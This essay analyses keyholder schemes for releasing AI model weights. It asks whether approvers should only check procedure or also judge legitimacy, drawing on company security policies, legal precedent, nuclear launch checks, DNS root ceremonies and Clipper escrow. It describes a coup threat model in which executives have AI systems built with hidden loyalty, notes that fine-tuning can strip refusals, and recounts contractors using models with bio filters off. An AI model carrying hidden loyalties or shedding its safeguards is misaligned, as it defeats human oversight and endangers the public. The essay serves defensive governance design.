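# Keyholders for AI model weights: checking procedure or judging legitimacy

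## Who can release a model's weights, and why it matters

Under a keyholder scheme for AI model weights, several people must agree before anyone can obtain a copy of an advanced AI model. The weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that make up a trained model. Training sets their values at great expense, but afterward anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The company keeps the stored weights locked and gives a small group of people, the keyholders, either a right of approval or a share of a cryptographic key. It also sets a quorum, the number of keyholders who must approve, such as three of five. Under the strictest proposals, this requirement applies to anyone who asks for access (the requester), including the company's chief executive.

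Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide what the keyholders should check. A procedural keyholder must approve any request that followed the prescribed steps, while a judging keyholder must also decide whether the request is legitimate, and may refuse one that followed every step. Little published work on AI discusses this choice. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have described locks on their weights that need more than one person to open, but neither description covers how those people should decide.

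### What a copy gives its holder

A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send text in and get text back. The company can limit misuse with classifiers (separate programs that read the traffic and block dangerous requests or answers), logs, staff who can close an account, and the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the weights are valuable because someone who gets hold of them can use the model without these protections. A copy of the weights does not include the company's classifiers or logs. It does keep the trained refusals, but further training can remove them, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's technical report on the same change, notes that this is probably easy.

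The report also explains why long, undisturbed access is more useful to an attacker than a leaked answer or two. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that an AI model would add to the danger of biological and similar weapons mainly by helping with slow processes that take repeated exchanges. The company would have weeks to notice such exchanges on its own servers, but nobody would be monitoring them on a private cluster.

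A guardrail-free model is a version of a model without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Wanting one, or something close to one, doesn't prove bad intent. Some legitimate science overlaps with dangerous science, so Anthropic exempts vetted customers from particular classifiers. It still monitors those customers and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on. It can do both only because the model is still running on systems it can access.

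An incident from 2026 shows the difference between using a running model and obtaining its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, was available to them for roughly two weeks without the classifiers that block biological misuse. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access, because a company cannot remotely disable a copy and whoever holds one can duplicate it.

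So a decision to release weights is much harder to undo than a decision to let someone use a model. But locking the weights would not have stopped the contractors in the incident from using a very capable model with some of its filters off. An executive with private, unlogged use of a guardrail-free model on the company's own machines would also have most of what a copy offers, for as long as nobody interfered. Controls on running models have to address that danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers such controls: sandboxes during research, close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. Keyholders have the narrower role of controlling when a model leaves the reach of those controls.

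### How five people can share one key

The company uses ordinary encryption to scramble the stored weights with a secret number, the key, and the file is useless without it. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way of dividing such a key. His method relies on the fact that it takes three points to fix a curve of the form f(x) = s + ax + bx². Suppose the key s is 7 and a machine randomly picks a = 3 and b = 2. The five holders receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three holders can calculate the height at x = 0, which is the key. The first three, for example, compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot find the key by pooling their shares, because for every possible key some curve passes through both their points. Real systems use numbers of seventy-odd digits and arithmetic that wraps around at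 a large prime, so that two shares leave every possible key exactly as likely as before.

With five keyholders and a quorum of three, releasing the weights takes three people, and so does blocking a release, because two refusals still leave three people who can approve it. A higher quorum makes blocking easier, but it also makes an honest request more likely to fail because a keyholder is unavailable.

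Many companies would find it simpler to use software that waits for three people to click "approve" than to divide a key mathematically among them. But whoever administers the software may be able to change the rule or approve on someone else's behalf, and their boss could order them to do so. A divided key prevents this, but other risks remain. Once three holders have combined their shares, the whole key exists somewhere, so the scheme needs a way to destroy or replace it. A model that is serving customers also has to have its weights unlocked in the memory of the machines that run it, so a divided key on the stored file gives little protection unless the engineers who maintain those machines are subject to separate controls.

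### Thieves, and people who can simply ask

Most work on protecting model weights has focused on theft. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which catalogued 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights and defined five levels of security. Each level is meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, still uses these levels and recommends roughly the fourth for developers of highly capable models.

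Defences against theft make unauthorised copying slow, conspicuous or impossible. One measure Anthropic introduced in 2025 limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that stealing them at the limited rate would take a long time, giving the security team time to notice. The limit does not stop transfers that the company has approved, because it has to allow those.

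A chief executive can ask for a model's weights instead of stealing them, and the people who would have to refuse depend on him or her for their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, contains the fullest argument for treating this as a danger in its own right. It starts from past seizures of power, in which even dictators needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the plan. AI systems that can do those people's jobs would remove that check, and a very small group with sole access to the best systems might then do what used to take thousands of accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups* regards the leaders of AI companies as especially well placed to do this, because they could have obedient AI systems build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to them, without any human engineer knowing.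 On computer security, it ranks insiders as the most significant threat, especially senior executives "who might have or demand permissions" that give access to models without guardrails.

The coup scenario is hypothetical. Forethought offers no case of an AI executive attempting one, and in April 2025 it wrote that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the day. How much weight the scenario deserves is open to dispute, but the point about permissions holds without it. A leader in a hurry may sincerely believe that an important customer needs the model tonight and that the security team is being too cautious. A foreign service may have blackmailed the leader, or an impostor may be sending messages from the leader's account. Anthropic lists coercion of employees among the ways an attacker might reach the weights, and the most useful employee to coerce is the one whose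 requests nobody questions. Attackers have less reason to threaten a chief executive if the lock on the weights binds that executive too.

Forethought suggests three ways to keep guardrail-free models out of the wrong hands. The company could let staff use them only through an interface that logs and monitors every use, require permission from several parties for access, or avoid training such models at all. The third option is difficult because research staff do further training all the time, and any of it may turn a well-behaved model into one that breaks its rules. Forethought's paper covers multi-party permission in half a sentence, without specifying how many parties there should be, who they should be or what they should ask.

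Its other security proposals cover dangers that keyholders would miss. It recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code that goes into a model. It also recommends that the company compute a fingerprint of the weights straight after training, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it in several safe places. Checking the fingerprint later would show whether somebody had tampered with the original weights, which keyholders would not notice because they control who takes a copy out.

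Forethought concedes that many of these measures slow work down or create legal risk, and that a leader bent on power could remove them. But it argues that a measure is harder to remove once it is established, well justified and imposes little burden. That seems right, but it also means that a keyholder scheme the chief executive can abolish by memo offers protection only to the extent that embarrassment deters them from abolishing it.

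### What the companies have published

The most detailed public account of controls on access to model weights is still Anthropic's from 2025. Under what Anthropic calls two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity. The employee must also provide a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says this leaves fewer open access routes to monitor and makes an attacker who has taken over any one account less likely to reach the weights.

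The second of those benefits shows what problem the control was built for. If an attacker in another country has hijacked an engineer's account, it may be enough for a colleague to glance at the request and ask the engineer, "is this really you?" Anthropic also describes the step as peer review, which suggests a closer check, but the published description does not include the standard by which the second person decides. The standard could be that the justification box has text in it, or that the reason given is a good one. The description also omits who the second person is, whether the requester may choose them, and what happens if the requester is their superior. Anthropic may well have internal rules on all of this.

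The security standard that the control serves had a limit that matters even more here, because it covered only one of the two kinds of insider risk that Anthropic distinguished in 2025. It covered "basic" insider risk, which comes from people without access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insider risk, which comes from people who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. By that definition, everyone entitled to file a request under two-party control is a sophisticated insider. This group is far larger than the executives, since it includes any engineer with the right to ask. The control may still catch a dishonest insider of this kind, but Anthropic did not commit to that, and it listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among the improvements still to come.

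OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has less detail. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval", multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. The framework has no details on who approves or on what grounds. Against insiders, OpenAI lists screening, regular training and internal monitoring for unusual activity. These are sensible precautions against a rogue employee, but none is well suited to a chief executive, whose subordinates run the screening and read the alerts.

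In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic says openly that controls should apply even to a company's leaders. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once AI can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help towards a catastrophe. It expects this to require an internal usage policy, together with compartments, controls or monitoring that stop staff from getting round it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

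The recommendation covers evasion of a usage policy in general. The same passage mentions unauthorised changes to models but not keyholders, and a company could try to satisfy the wording with monitoring alone. The recommendation is also in the industry column, and Anthropic writes of all the recommendations in that column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer holds back while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument has some force when applied to pausing development. It is a weaker reason for not binding one's own chief executive, which would add some friction and perhaps slow the company, but would hardly make it fall behind its competitors. In its own column of the same row, Anthropic promises to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for, among other things,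 worrying behaviour by insiders. That would help people find out what an executive had done, though a copy of the weights might already have been taken by then.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, keeps the sentence about the chief executive unchanged and in the same column. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which heads this row of the table. The company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. By Anthropic's own reckoning, then, a developer at this stage should have controls that bind its chief executive.

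So far, outsiders have appeared in these plans as inspectors. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who wants independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and simulated cyberattacks to test how well the companies protect their weights from theft. The July policy also provides for an external party to review the company's risk reports. An auditor with that much access could discover that a lock was missing or that staff routinely bypassed it, but could not refuse a request when someone made it, which is a keyholder's only power. Neither Anthropic's 2025 report nor OpenAI's framework describes a keyholder from outside the company.

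### The example request

We can test each idea about keyholders against an invented case. Five people hold keys to the weights of a company's newest model, and any three of them can release the weights. At 18:00 the chief executive asks for a copy of the model without guardrails to be on a separate cluster by midnight, saying it is for urgent classified government work. The forms are complete, and the head of security has countersigned them.

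Under two-party control as Anthropic described it in 2025, this request would probably have been approved already, because it has a justification and a second person who appears competent has authorised it. The five keyholders are an additional barrier, and what they add depends on what their role requires them to ask.

The story on the form could be true. A government agency may be dealing with an attack on its networks and need a model that will analyze hostile code without refusing. Secret material would have to stay on isolated machines, which would explain the separate cluster. Secrecy would also explain why the form reveals so little. Or the chief executive may want a private copy that nobody can monitor, and may have chosen the word "classified" to discourage questions and midnight to leave little time for phone calls. Another possibility is that the agency has a real emergency but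 needs only a monitored exemption from two or three filters, and someone in the chief executive's office asked for everything because that was quicker. In each case, the keyholders receive the same form, with the same countersignature, at 18:00.

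## Checking procedure and judging legitimacy as two different duties

The duty the company gave the five keyholders determines whether they need to find out which story behind the chief executive's request is true.

A procedural keyholder checks whether the requester followed the prescribed steps. The keyholder considers only the evidence the procedure lists, such as the form, the countersignature and the record of the identity check. Rumours about the chief executive and the keyholder's own opinion of the project don't count. The keyholder may refuse only if a step is missing or defective, and must otherwise approve. Witnesses at cryptographic key ceremonies, who watch technicians carry out a script, do this kind of job. A procedural keyholder fails by approving without looking, overlooking a forged signature, or refusing on grounds outside the procedure.

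A judging keyholder must also decide whether the request is legitimate, which means that the requester has real authority to make it, the purpose is permitted, the scope is no wider than that purpose needs, and the description is true. She may look beyond the form by questioning the requester, phoning the customer, consulting an expert, or considering circumstances such as the chief executive fighting with the board. She may refuse if any of the four conditions fails or, under the stricter standards described below, if nobody has shown that it holds.

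She does the job badly if she approves without forming a view on those points, or refuses on some other ground. Refusing on other grounds is a real risk, because a power to judge legitimacy can grow into a power to run the company. Suppose the chief executive wants to supply a customer she dislikes, at a price she thinks foolish. If the four conditions hold, the request is legitimate, and she should raise her objection elsewhere rather than refuse. So somebody has to write down the permitted purposes in advance. Forethought treats the rules for legitimate use of AI as a separate task from the technical measures that enforce them, and a keyholder who judges legitimacy needs those rules to do her job.

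### Ministerial and discretionary duties

American law draws a similar line between the duties of public officials. The standard definition of a ministerial duty comes from *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). After the Civil War, Congress placed ten Southern states under military commanders, overriding President Andrew Johnson's veto, and Mississippi asked the U.S. Supreme Court to forbid him to carry out the law. The state argued that his task was merely ministerial, since his vetoes proved that he would not be doing it if he had any choice. The Court disagreed. It said that a ministerial duty leaves nothing to discretion and is "a simple, definite duty, arising under conditions admitted or proved to exist". Choosing generals and deciding how many troops they need requires discretion, even if the president does it reluctantly.

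A procedural keyholder's duty is ministerial in this sense. She has no discretion, but she must confirm that the conditions for approval are met, because she has no duty to approve until they are.

The Court's opinion also discusses *Kendall v. United States* (1838), in which an official had refused to carry out a duty. Congress had told the Postmaster General to credit two mail contractors with whatever sum the Solicitor of the Treasury found that the government owed them, and he refused to credit part of it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had "no discretion whatever" in the matter. It also rejected the argument that the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out let him forbid an official to obey this one. A ministerial duty therefore limits the official's superior as well as the official. By the same logic, a chief executive could not tell a procedural keyholder to delay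 a rival's valid request or to approve an incomplete request.

In *Kendall*, one official judged and another acted on the judgment. Procedural keyholders make good sense in an arrangement like that. But if nobody has judged the request before it reaches them, all five can check the procedure correctly and still release the weights for a purpose no one has examined. In the example request, the head of security's countersignature might mean that he or she approved the purpose, or only that the paperwork was in order.

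Discretionary duties work differently. *The Secretary v. McGarrahan* (1869) concerned grants of public land in California, which required "proofs, hearing, and decision". The buyer had to prove that he met the terms of the law, and a court could not reopen the department's decision. Officials with discretion must still make a decision, however. In an 1888 pension case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a judge may compel an official who "refuses to act at all", but will not interfere with how officials interpret the law in their ordinary work. A keyholder who must judge legitimacy fails in this duty to decide if she leaves an awkward request unanswered until the requester gives up, even though she never approved anything improper.

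The comparison with public officials defines the two duties well, but keyholders lack most of the legal structure behind those definitions. Congress sets an official's duty, the courts can enforce it, and liability differs between the two kinds of duty. A keyholder's duty comes from a company document, so she has no statute to cite when the chief executive pressures her.

### Two meanings of "rubber stamp"

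Critics may call procedural keyholders rubber stamps because approval follows automatically once the steps are complete. People also use the phrase for a board or court that neglects its duty to deliberate. Since a procedural keyholder may be doing a limited job well, "rubber-stamping" is clearer if it refers only to neglect, meaning approval without the check that one's role requires, whether that role is to check procedure or to judge legitimacy.

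| Assigned duty | Check done | Check skipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Check procedure** | Verifies each prescribed step, approves if all are in order and refuses if not. An honest procedural role, even if critics call it a rubber stamp. | Approves without verifying the steps. Rubber-stamping. |
| **Judge legitimacy** | Looks into authority, purpose, scope and truthfulness, then decides. | Approves without forming a view on them, perhaps after confirming that the form is complete. Rubber-stamping. |

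A keyholder who reads the form, confirms the countersignature and approves the request has done her whole job if her duty is to check procedure, but has failed if her duty is to judge legitimacy. An observer could not tell whether she had failed without knowing which duty the company had assigned her. Anthropic left outsiders in that position in 2025, when it described its two-party control as a form of peer review without saying what standard the reviewer applies.

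Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, engineers at Google, use the phrase for neglect in their chapter on access control, *Design for Least Privilege* (2020). They warn that audits "can become rubber stamps" in a company whose culture does not take them seriously. They want an auditor to know what an action does and ideally why the person needed to do it, so an auditor who only confirms that a log entry exists belongs in the bottom right of the table. They also advise anyone building an approval system to make sure first that people are able to say no. Procedural keyholders need that ability too. If a junior employee cannot send back an incomplete form from the chief executive, the company has no procedural check, even if its policy requires one.

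A procedural keyholder can also commit the opposite fault, finding every step in order but refusing anyway because she distrusts the purpose. The table leaves this out because she has done the check and then ignored the result. The Postmaster General did much the same when he substituted his own view of the debt for the Solicitor's. She may well be right about the purpose, and if the danger is grave enough she may be right to break the rule. But a company that tolerates such refusals is letting keyholders judge legitimacy without the information or limits they should have. She could instead report her suspicion to someone whose job includes judging. If nobody has that job, the scheme itself is flawed, and her refusal hides that flaw.

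### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a US Air Force helicopter pilot who had rescued downed airmen in the Vietnam War, was training in California to become a nuclear missile officer. According to Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he learned a routine in which two officers decoded a launch order separately, compared their results and turned their keys at the same moment, so that neither could launch alone. Hering was satisfied with those checks. After a lesson that touched on striking first, he asked the instructor what checks applied to the person who gave the order.

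In the famous version of his question, which Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* repeats, he asked how he could know that the order "came from a sane president". The instructor asked him to put the question in writing. In his letter, he worries about "an invalid, unlawful order" and about placing blind faith in one man's judgment. He also writes that he would turn the key, though with "a conflict of conscience".

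The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. At his board of inquiry, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), it maintained that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether an order was lawful. Hering said in an interview that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He asked for a different posting, but his superiors withheld his promotion and took away his flight status and security clearance. After two years of appeals he had to leave the service, and he became a long-haul truck driver.

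General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, gave a less sympathetic account. He wrote that Hering kept attaching conditions to his promise to turn the key: the order had to be authentic, and Hering had to think it legal, required by the circumstances, and a rational moral necessity. When Radiolab read this to Hering, he flatly denied having said it. In Dougherty's account, Hering wanted to be a judging keyholder, and the Air Force had obvious reasons not to want one in a bunker. By his own account, Hering was prepared to do a procedural job but wanted to hear that somebody above him was judging whether the order was legitimate.

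The Air Force could not tell him so, because nobody had that job. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, told Radiolab that advisers may counsel the president but that no one has the right to countermand the decision. At a November 2017 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the chairman said that once an order is "given and verified," no one can revoke it. The codes and paired keys established that the order came from the president, but not that he had a good reason for it.

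The military's defence of the arrangement doesn't carry over to model weights. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, told Radiolab that deterrence works only if an enemy believes a response will follow, so officers who make up their own minds would weaken it. Perry added that a president facing incoming missiles would have six or seven minutes to decide. A company doesn't deter an enemy by being certain to release its weights on demand, and even the example request allows six hours. But the gap that Hering found can occur in any chain of approval. Each person can verify the person above them without anyone having examined the reasons of the person at the top.

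Barrett and colleagues define two standard terms in software engineering. Authentication is verifying someone's identity, and authorization is evaluating whether a request from that person should be permitted. In practice, software authorizes a request by checking it against a written policy on, for example, who can access a file. A chief executive will usually pass both tests, because the account is genuine and the policy gives chief executives wide access. Neither test determines whether a particular use of that access is proper, which a keyholder judging legitimacy has to decide.

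### Standards between the extremes

Whether or not Hering ever recited it, Dougherty's list shows that a keyholder has several options between only checking a code and deciding everything afresh. Courts face the same choice when they review other people's decisions, and four of their standards apply fairly well to keyholders.

Under formal completeness, the procedural role, the keyholder checks only whether every required item is present and genuine. The forms in the example request are complete, so once the keyholders have confirmed that the head of security countersigned, they must approve the request, whatever the real reason for it. They could do so by half past six.

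The next standard adds one exception, which is that the keyholder must refuse a manifestly illegal request, meaning one whose illegality is obvious without investigation. Military law expects roughly this of soldiers, who must normally obey orders but have no excuse for carrying out a flagrantly criminal one. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, suggests that this exception might stop very little. He has faith that the armed forces would avoid carrying out an "obviously bonkers" nuclear order, but he doubts they would abort a merely ill-advised one that arrived correctly authenticated and formatted. A keyholder applying this standard would refuse a form that gave the purpose as blackmailing a minister. She would approve the example request because its stated purpose, classified government work, is ordinary. A chief executive with a worse purpose has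 no reason to write it on the form.

Even this narrow exception requires judgment, so a company that wants it has to include it in the keyholder's role. Otherwise, a keyholder who refuses an outrageous request is committing the Postmaster General's fault, and the company is relying on her to do so. Wellerstein has a good reply to people who count on such disobedience in the nuclear case. He writes that the idea that a system won't work as intended "is not a real 'check'".

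Reasonableness is the first standard under which the example request is not approved immediately. The keyholder asks whether a sensible person could grant it, given what the requester has shown. She need not agree with it herself, but gaps now count against the requester, much as the land buyer in *McGarrahan* had to qualify by "affirmative proofs". The form gives no reason for the deadline, or for needing a model with no guardrails when a monitored exemption from two or three filters might be enough. She would hold the request and ask about both. If the chief executive's office explained that the task really would trip most of the filters, and a known official at the agency confirmed this and the deadline, she would approve the request, even if she would have offered less. If the office had asked for more than it needed, it would probably submit a smaller request. A liar with a helper inside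 the agency could still get approval.

In a fresh decision on the merits, which lawyers call de novo review, the keyholder gives an existing countersignature no weight beyond the reasons behind it. She must satisfy herself on authority, purpose, scope and truthfulness, and she may refuse where a reasonable colleague would approve. For instance, she might accept that the chief executive's case for removing every filter is defensible and still conclude that removing three would be enough. In the example, she would have six hours to establish facts that the agency may be forbidden to tell her, so she would probably refuse at midnight even if the emergency were real. Even this standard covers only legitimacy, and does not entitle her to decide whether government work is good business.

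### Four hard cases

If an intruder takes over the chief executive's account and sends the request from it, whether a procedural keyholder catches this depends on the wording of one step. If the procedure calls for a message from the chief executive's account, the step is complete and she must approve. If it calls for the chief executive to confirm in person, the step fails and she must refuse, with no judgment involved. Barrett and colleagues note that approvers in a large organisation tend to use the same centrally managed computers, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm on a separately protected phone. Better procedure can largely solve this problem, and judgment is a poor substitute because a keyholder who emails questions to the stolen account will get the intruder's answers.

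Suppose the chief executive is genuine, has real authority and completes every step, but lies about the purpose. A procedural keyholder would approve the request, and she would have done her job well. More steps will help only if one of them requires someone to judge the purpose. The company could require a letter from the agency confirming what it needs. An official there would then have the role of the Solicitor of the Treasury, and the keyholder would check that the letter was genuine and rely on the official's judgment.

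A rewritten procedure is a harder case. Suppose the rules required the consent of the board's chair until yesterday, when the chief executive deleted that line, and today's request satisfies the rules as they stand. A procedural keyholder who applies the current text must approve it. The legal comparison fails here because the Postmaster General's instructions came from Congress and he could not amend them, whereas a company's procedure may come from the requester's own office. A recent amendment is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic's public log shows two updates to its safety policy and plans in April 2026, and the second strengthened oversight by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside its management, approve the choice of external reviewers.

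The remedy is to make the procedure cover changes to itself. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the manual for an approval system sold by a cloud data company, describes a modest version. While an approval policy is active, the software stops administrators from deleting any of its approvers, and several people must approve a reset of an approver's password or a change to their email address. A company could likewise require its keyholders to approve any change to the release rules under the old rules, with a delay before the new ones take effect. A keyholder who only checks procedure could then properly refuse the chief executive's request, because yesterday's deletion was invalid. A keyholder who judges legitimacy could refuse even without such a rule, since the timing of the change is evidence about the purpose.

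Barrett and colleagues also recommend that large computer systems have an emergency bypass, a "breakglass" mechanism named after fire alarms, which skips the authorization system completely. Its main use is to let engineers back in when a faulty update has locked everyone out. They would restrict it to a small team, make it available only from physically secured rooms, monitor every use and test it regularly. A colleague who knows the work reviews each use afterward and can spot someone who repeatedly uses the bypass to reach things they don't need.

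If a keyholder scheme has such an emergency bypass and lets the requester declare the emergency, a chief executive could declare one and get the weights without asking either kind of keyholder. Having someone else declare the emergency helps, but review afterward is still a weak safeguard, because the company cannot recall a copy of the weights the way it can repair a bad change to a server. In most emergencies, a company needs a working service on its own machines. A bypass could unlock the weights only there, under the usual monitoring, and leave every request for a copy, even an urgent one, to the keyholders.

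## How a keyholder who checks procedure works, and what gets past

People outside the AI industry have already worked out how to use keyholders who check procedure. Since 2010, volunteers have helped guard the key at the top of the internet's naming system, and in the 1990s the US government planned to have two of its agencies hold the keys to encrypted telephones. Both schemes have detailed public rules, so we can see what their keyholders check and what they take on trust.

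### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates a name such as example.org into the numeric address of a machine. Digital signatures let a computer check that the answer is genuine, and each signature relies on another above it, up to a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the root key. IANA is part of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Verisign, an American company, publishes the directory at the top of the system and signs it with its own working keys. IANA uses the root key to sign those working keys, one quarter's worth at a time, in a ceremony at one of two guarded sites in Virginia and California. The latest ceremony, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November and covered the first quarter of 2027.

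IANA calls the volunteers Trusted Community Representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 in active roles, including people from Chile, Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and Tanzania. They are technical specialists who put themselves forward. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) can become one. Fourteen of the 21 are Crypto Officers, seven for each site. The other seven each keep a smart card with a share of the key that decrypts the backups. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), five of those seven could together recover the operating key if the equipment at both sites failed.

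A Crypto Officer carries the key to a safe deposit box, not any part of the root key. The box opens only if the ceremony administrator, a member of staff, uses a second key at the same time. It holds a smart card in a tamper-evident bag. Three of the site's seven cards will activate the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the root key and signs with it internally. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a signing needs at least nine people: the administrator, two internal witnesses, two people who each know the combination of a different safe, a technician and three Crypto Officers.

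Everyone follows a script that IANA's staff write beforehand. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the keys it wants signed and sends it to IANA, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. Somebody might swap the file on the way, so IANA's staff compute its fingerprint and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. To check the file again in the ceremony room, a Verisign representative whom the participants know may read the fingerprint aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the signing software may verify that the file follows on from Verisign's previous one. The module then signs the keys, and the administrator copies out the result and switches the module off. Nobody leaves until the cards and equipment are back in sealed bags and locked in the safes.

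The Crypto Officers supply their cards and also watch the ceremony. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they give feedback during it and afterwards attest to the wider internet community that the staff conducted it properly. They do not decide whether Verisign's request deserves a signature. An officer may think that another company should run the directory, or that the directory should leave out some country's domain, but no step in the script takes her opinion into account.

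The officers have no contractual duty to attend. A signing needs three of the seven, so five could block it by staying at home, though perhaps not for long. If an officer's key is unavailable, staff force the box open under the 2022 procedure, with an internal witness and at least one Crypto Officer present. IANA evidently wrote that rule for lost keys, but it means the organisation that owns the safe can get into it. The officers therefore protect the root key mainly by being outsiders who would see this happen and could tell everyone.

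Keyholders for model weights would have a harder job than those for the DNS root key. Root signings are scheduled, nearly identical and concerned with public information, so anything unusual is easy to notice and IANA can broadcast the whole event. Each signature is valid for only 21 days, and the root key itself stays under guard. A request for weights may come without warning and for a secret purpose, and approving it hands over the weights themselves.

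### The Clipper chip's escrow agents

Crypto Officers can at least hear Verisign confirm that it made the request, whereas the keyholders in the Clipper scheme had to take the requester's word on the most important point.

In 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would scramble telephone calls so strongly that an eavesdropper would need that chip's unique key. To keep lawful wiretaps possible, the government would hold a copy of every key, split into two halves that were useless separately. In February 1994 it chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a computing division of the Treasury as escrow agents, each to hold one half. Harris, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a Senate subcommittee in *Key Escrow Encryption Program* (1994) that the agents had to have experience with sensitive material, have the public's confidence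 and be able to respond quickly at any hour.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) sets out the release rules. An agency that wanted a key had to send both agents a certification identifying itself, the person certifying, the chip, the decrypting device, and the date its permission to listen expired. The agency also had to certify that it had the necessary legal authorization and to identify the source of that authorization, for instance by a court docket number, but it did not have to attach the court's order. On receiving the certification, each agent "shall release" its half of the key.

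The escrow agents could check that the form had a docket number on it, but they could not examine the authority behind the number. The procedures did not entitle them to withhold a key while they read the order or telephoned the court. When a federal investigative agency made the certification, a government lawyer had to confirm it in writing, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable", by which time the escrow agents might already have released the key. After the escrow agents released keys, the Justice Department also had to verify that an authorization existed, though this check was optional for state and local wiretaps.

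Harris argued in defence that other people had already judged the request. A federal wiretap application went through the investigating agency, a supervising prosecutor and senior Justice Department officials before it reached a judge, who had to find probable cause. As in *Kendall*, one official made the judgment and another acted on it. But the escrow agents learned of the judge's decision only from the people who wanted the key. If the court had sent them a signed copy of its order, they could have compared the names and dates without reviewing the judge's decision. Some wiretaps also began under an emergency authorization, before any court had ruled, and the agents had no instruction to wait for the ruling.

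Seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals objected that the government had proposed the standard without announcing details such as who the escrow agents were and how they would operate, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1994). After the government named two agencies from its own executive branch as escrow agents, some people suggested adding a third from the courts or the private sector. Jerry Berman, director of the digital rights group EFF, testified that the policy threatened privacy without meeting the needs of the police, according to a summary in EFF's archive. EPIC's *Key Escrow* records that the National Research Council later called the risks of escrowed encryption considerable. Much of this opposition was to the government holding citizens' keys at all, an objection that doesn't apply to a company locking up its own model.

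Another weakness does apply to AI model weights. The release rules were a Justice Department directive, not a statute, so the government could have changed them without going to Congress or telling the public. The FBI, which was likely to make requests, was part of the same department. An honest escrow agent would have applied any new rules as faithfully as the old ones.

### Six checks for a release of weights

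A company could assemble a procedure for weights largely from the steps in these two schemes.

| Check | What the keyholder confirms | In the example request |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The people named on the form really made and signed the request. | She calls the chief executive and the head of security on numbers she already has. |
| **Authorization record** | Someone entitled to authorize this kind of release has done so. | She gets the head of security's confirmation directly, not through the chief executive's office. |
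| **Scope** | The form specifies exactly what will leave. | One copy of one version of the model, without the training code or other versions. |
| **Destination** | The form identifies the receiving machines, and they are on the approved list. | The serial numbers of the separate cluster. |
| **Expiry** | The permission ends at a stated time. | If nobody has made the copy by midnight, the keyholders must approve a new request. |
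| **Fingerprint** | The file is the one that the approval describes. | The number computed from the file matches the number on the form. |

Clipper's certification covered most of these points, including the serial number of the receiving device and an end date. The idea of using a fingerprint comes from the root ceremonies, and it matters more for weights because nobody can tell one set of weights from another by looking. IANA fingerprints Verisign's file with a standard function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same number.

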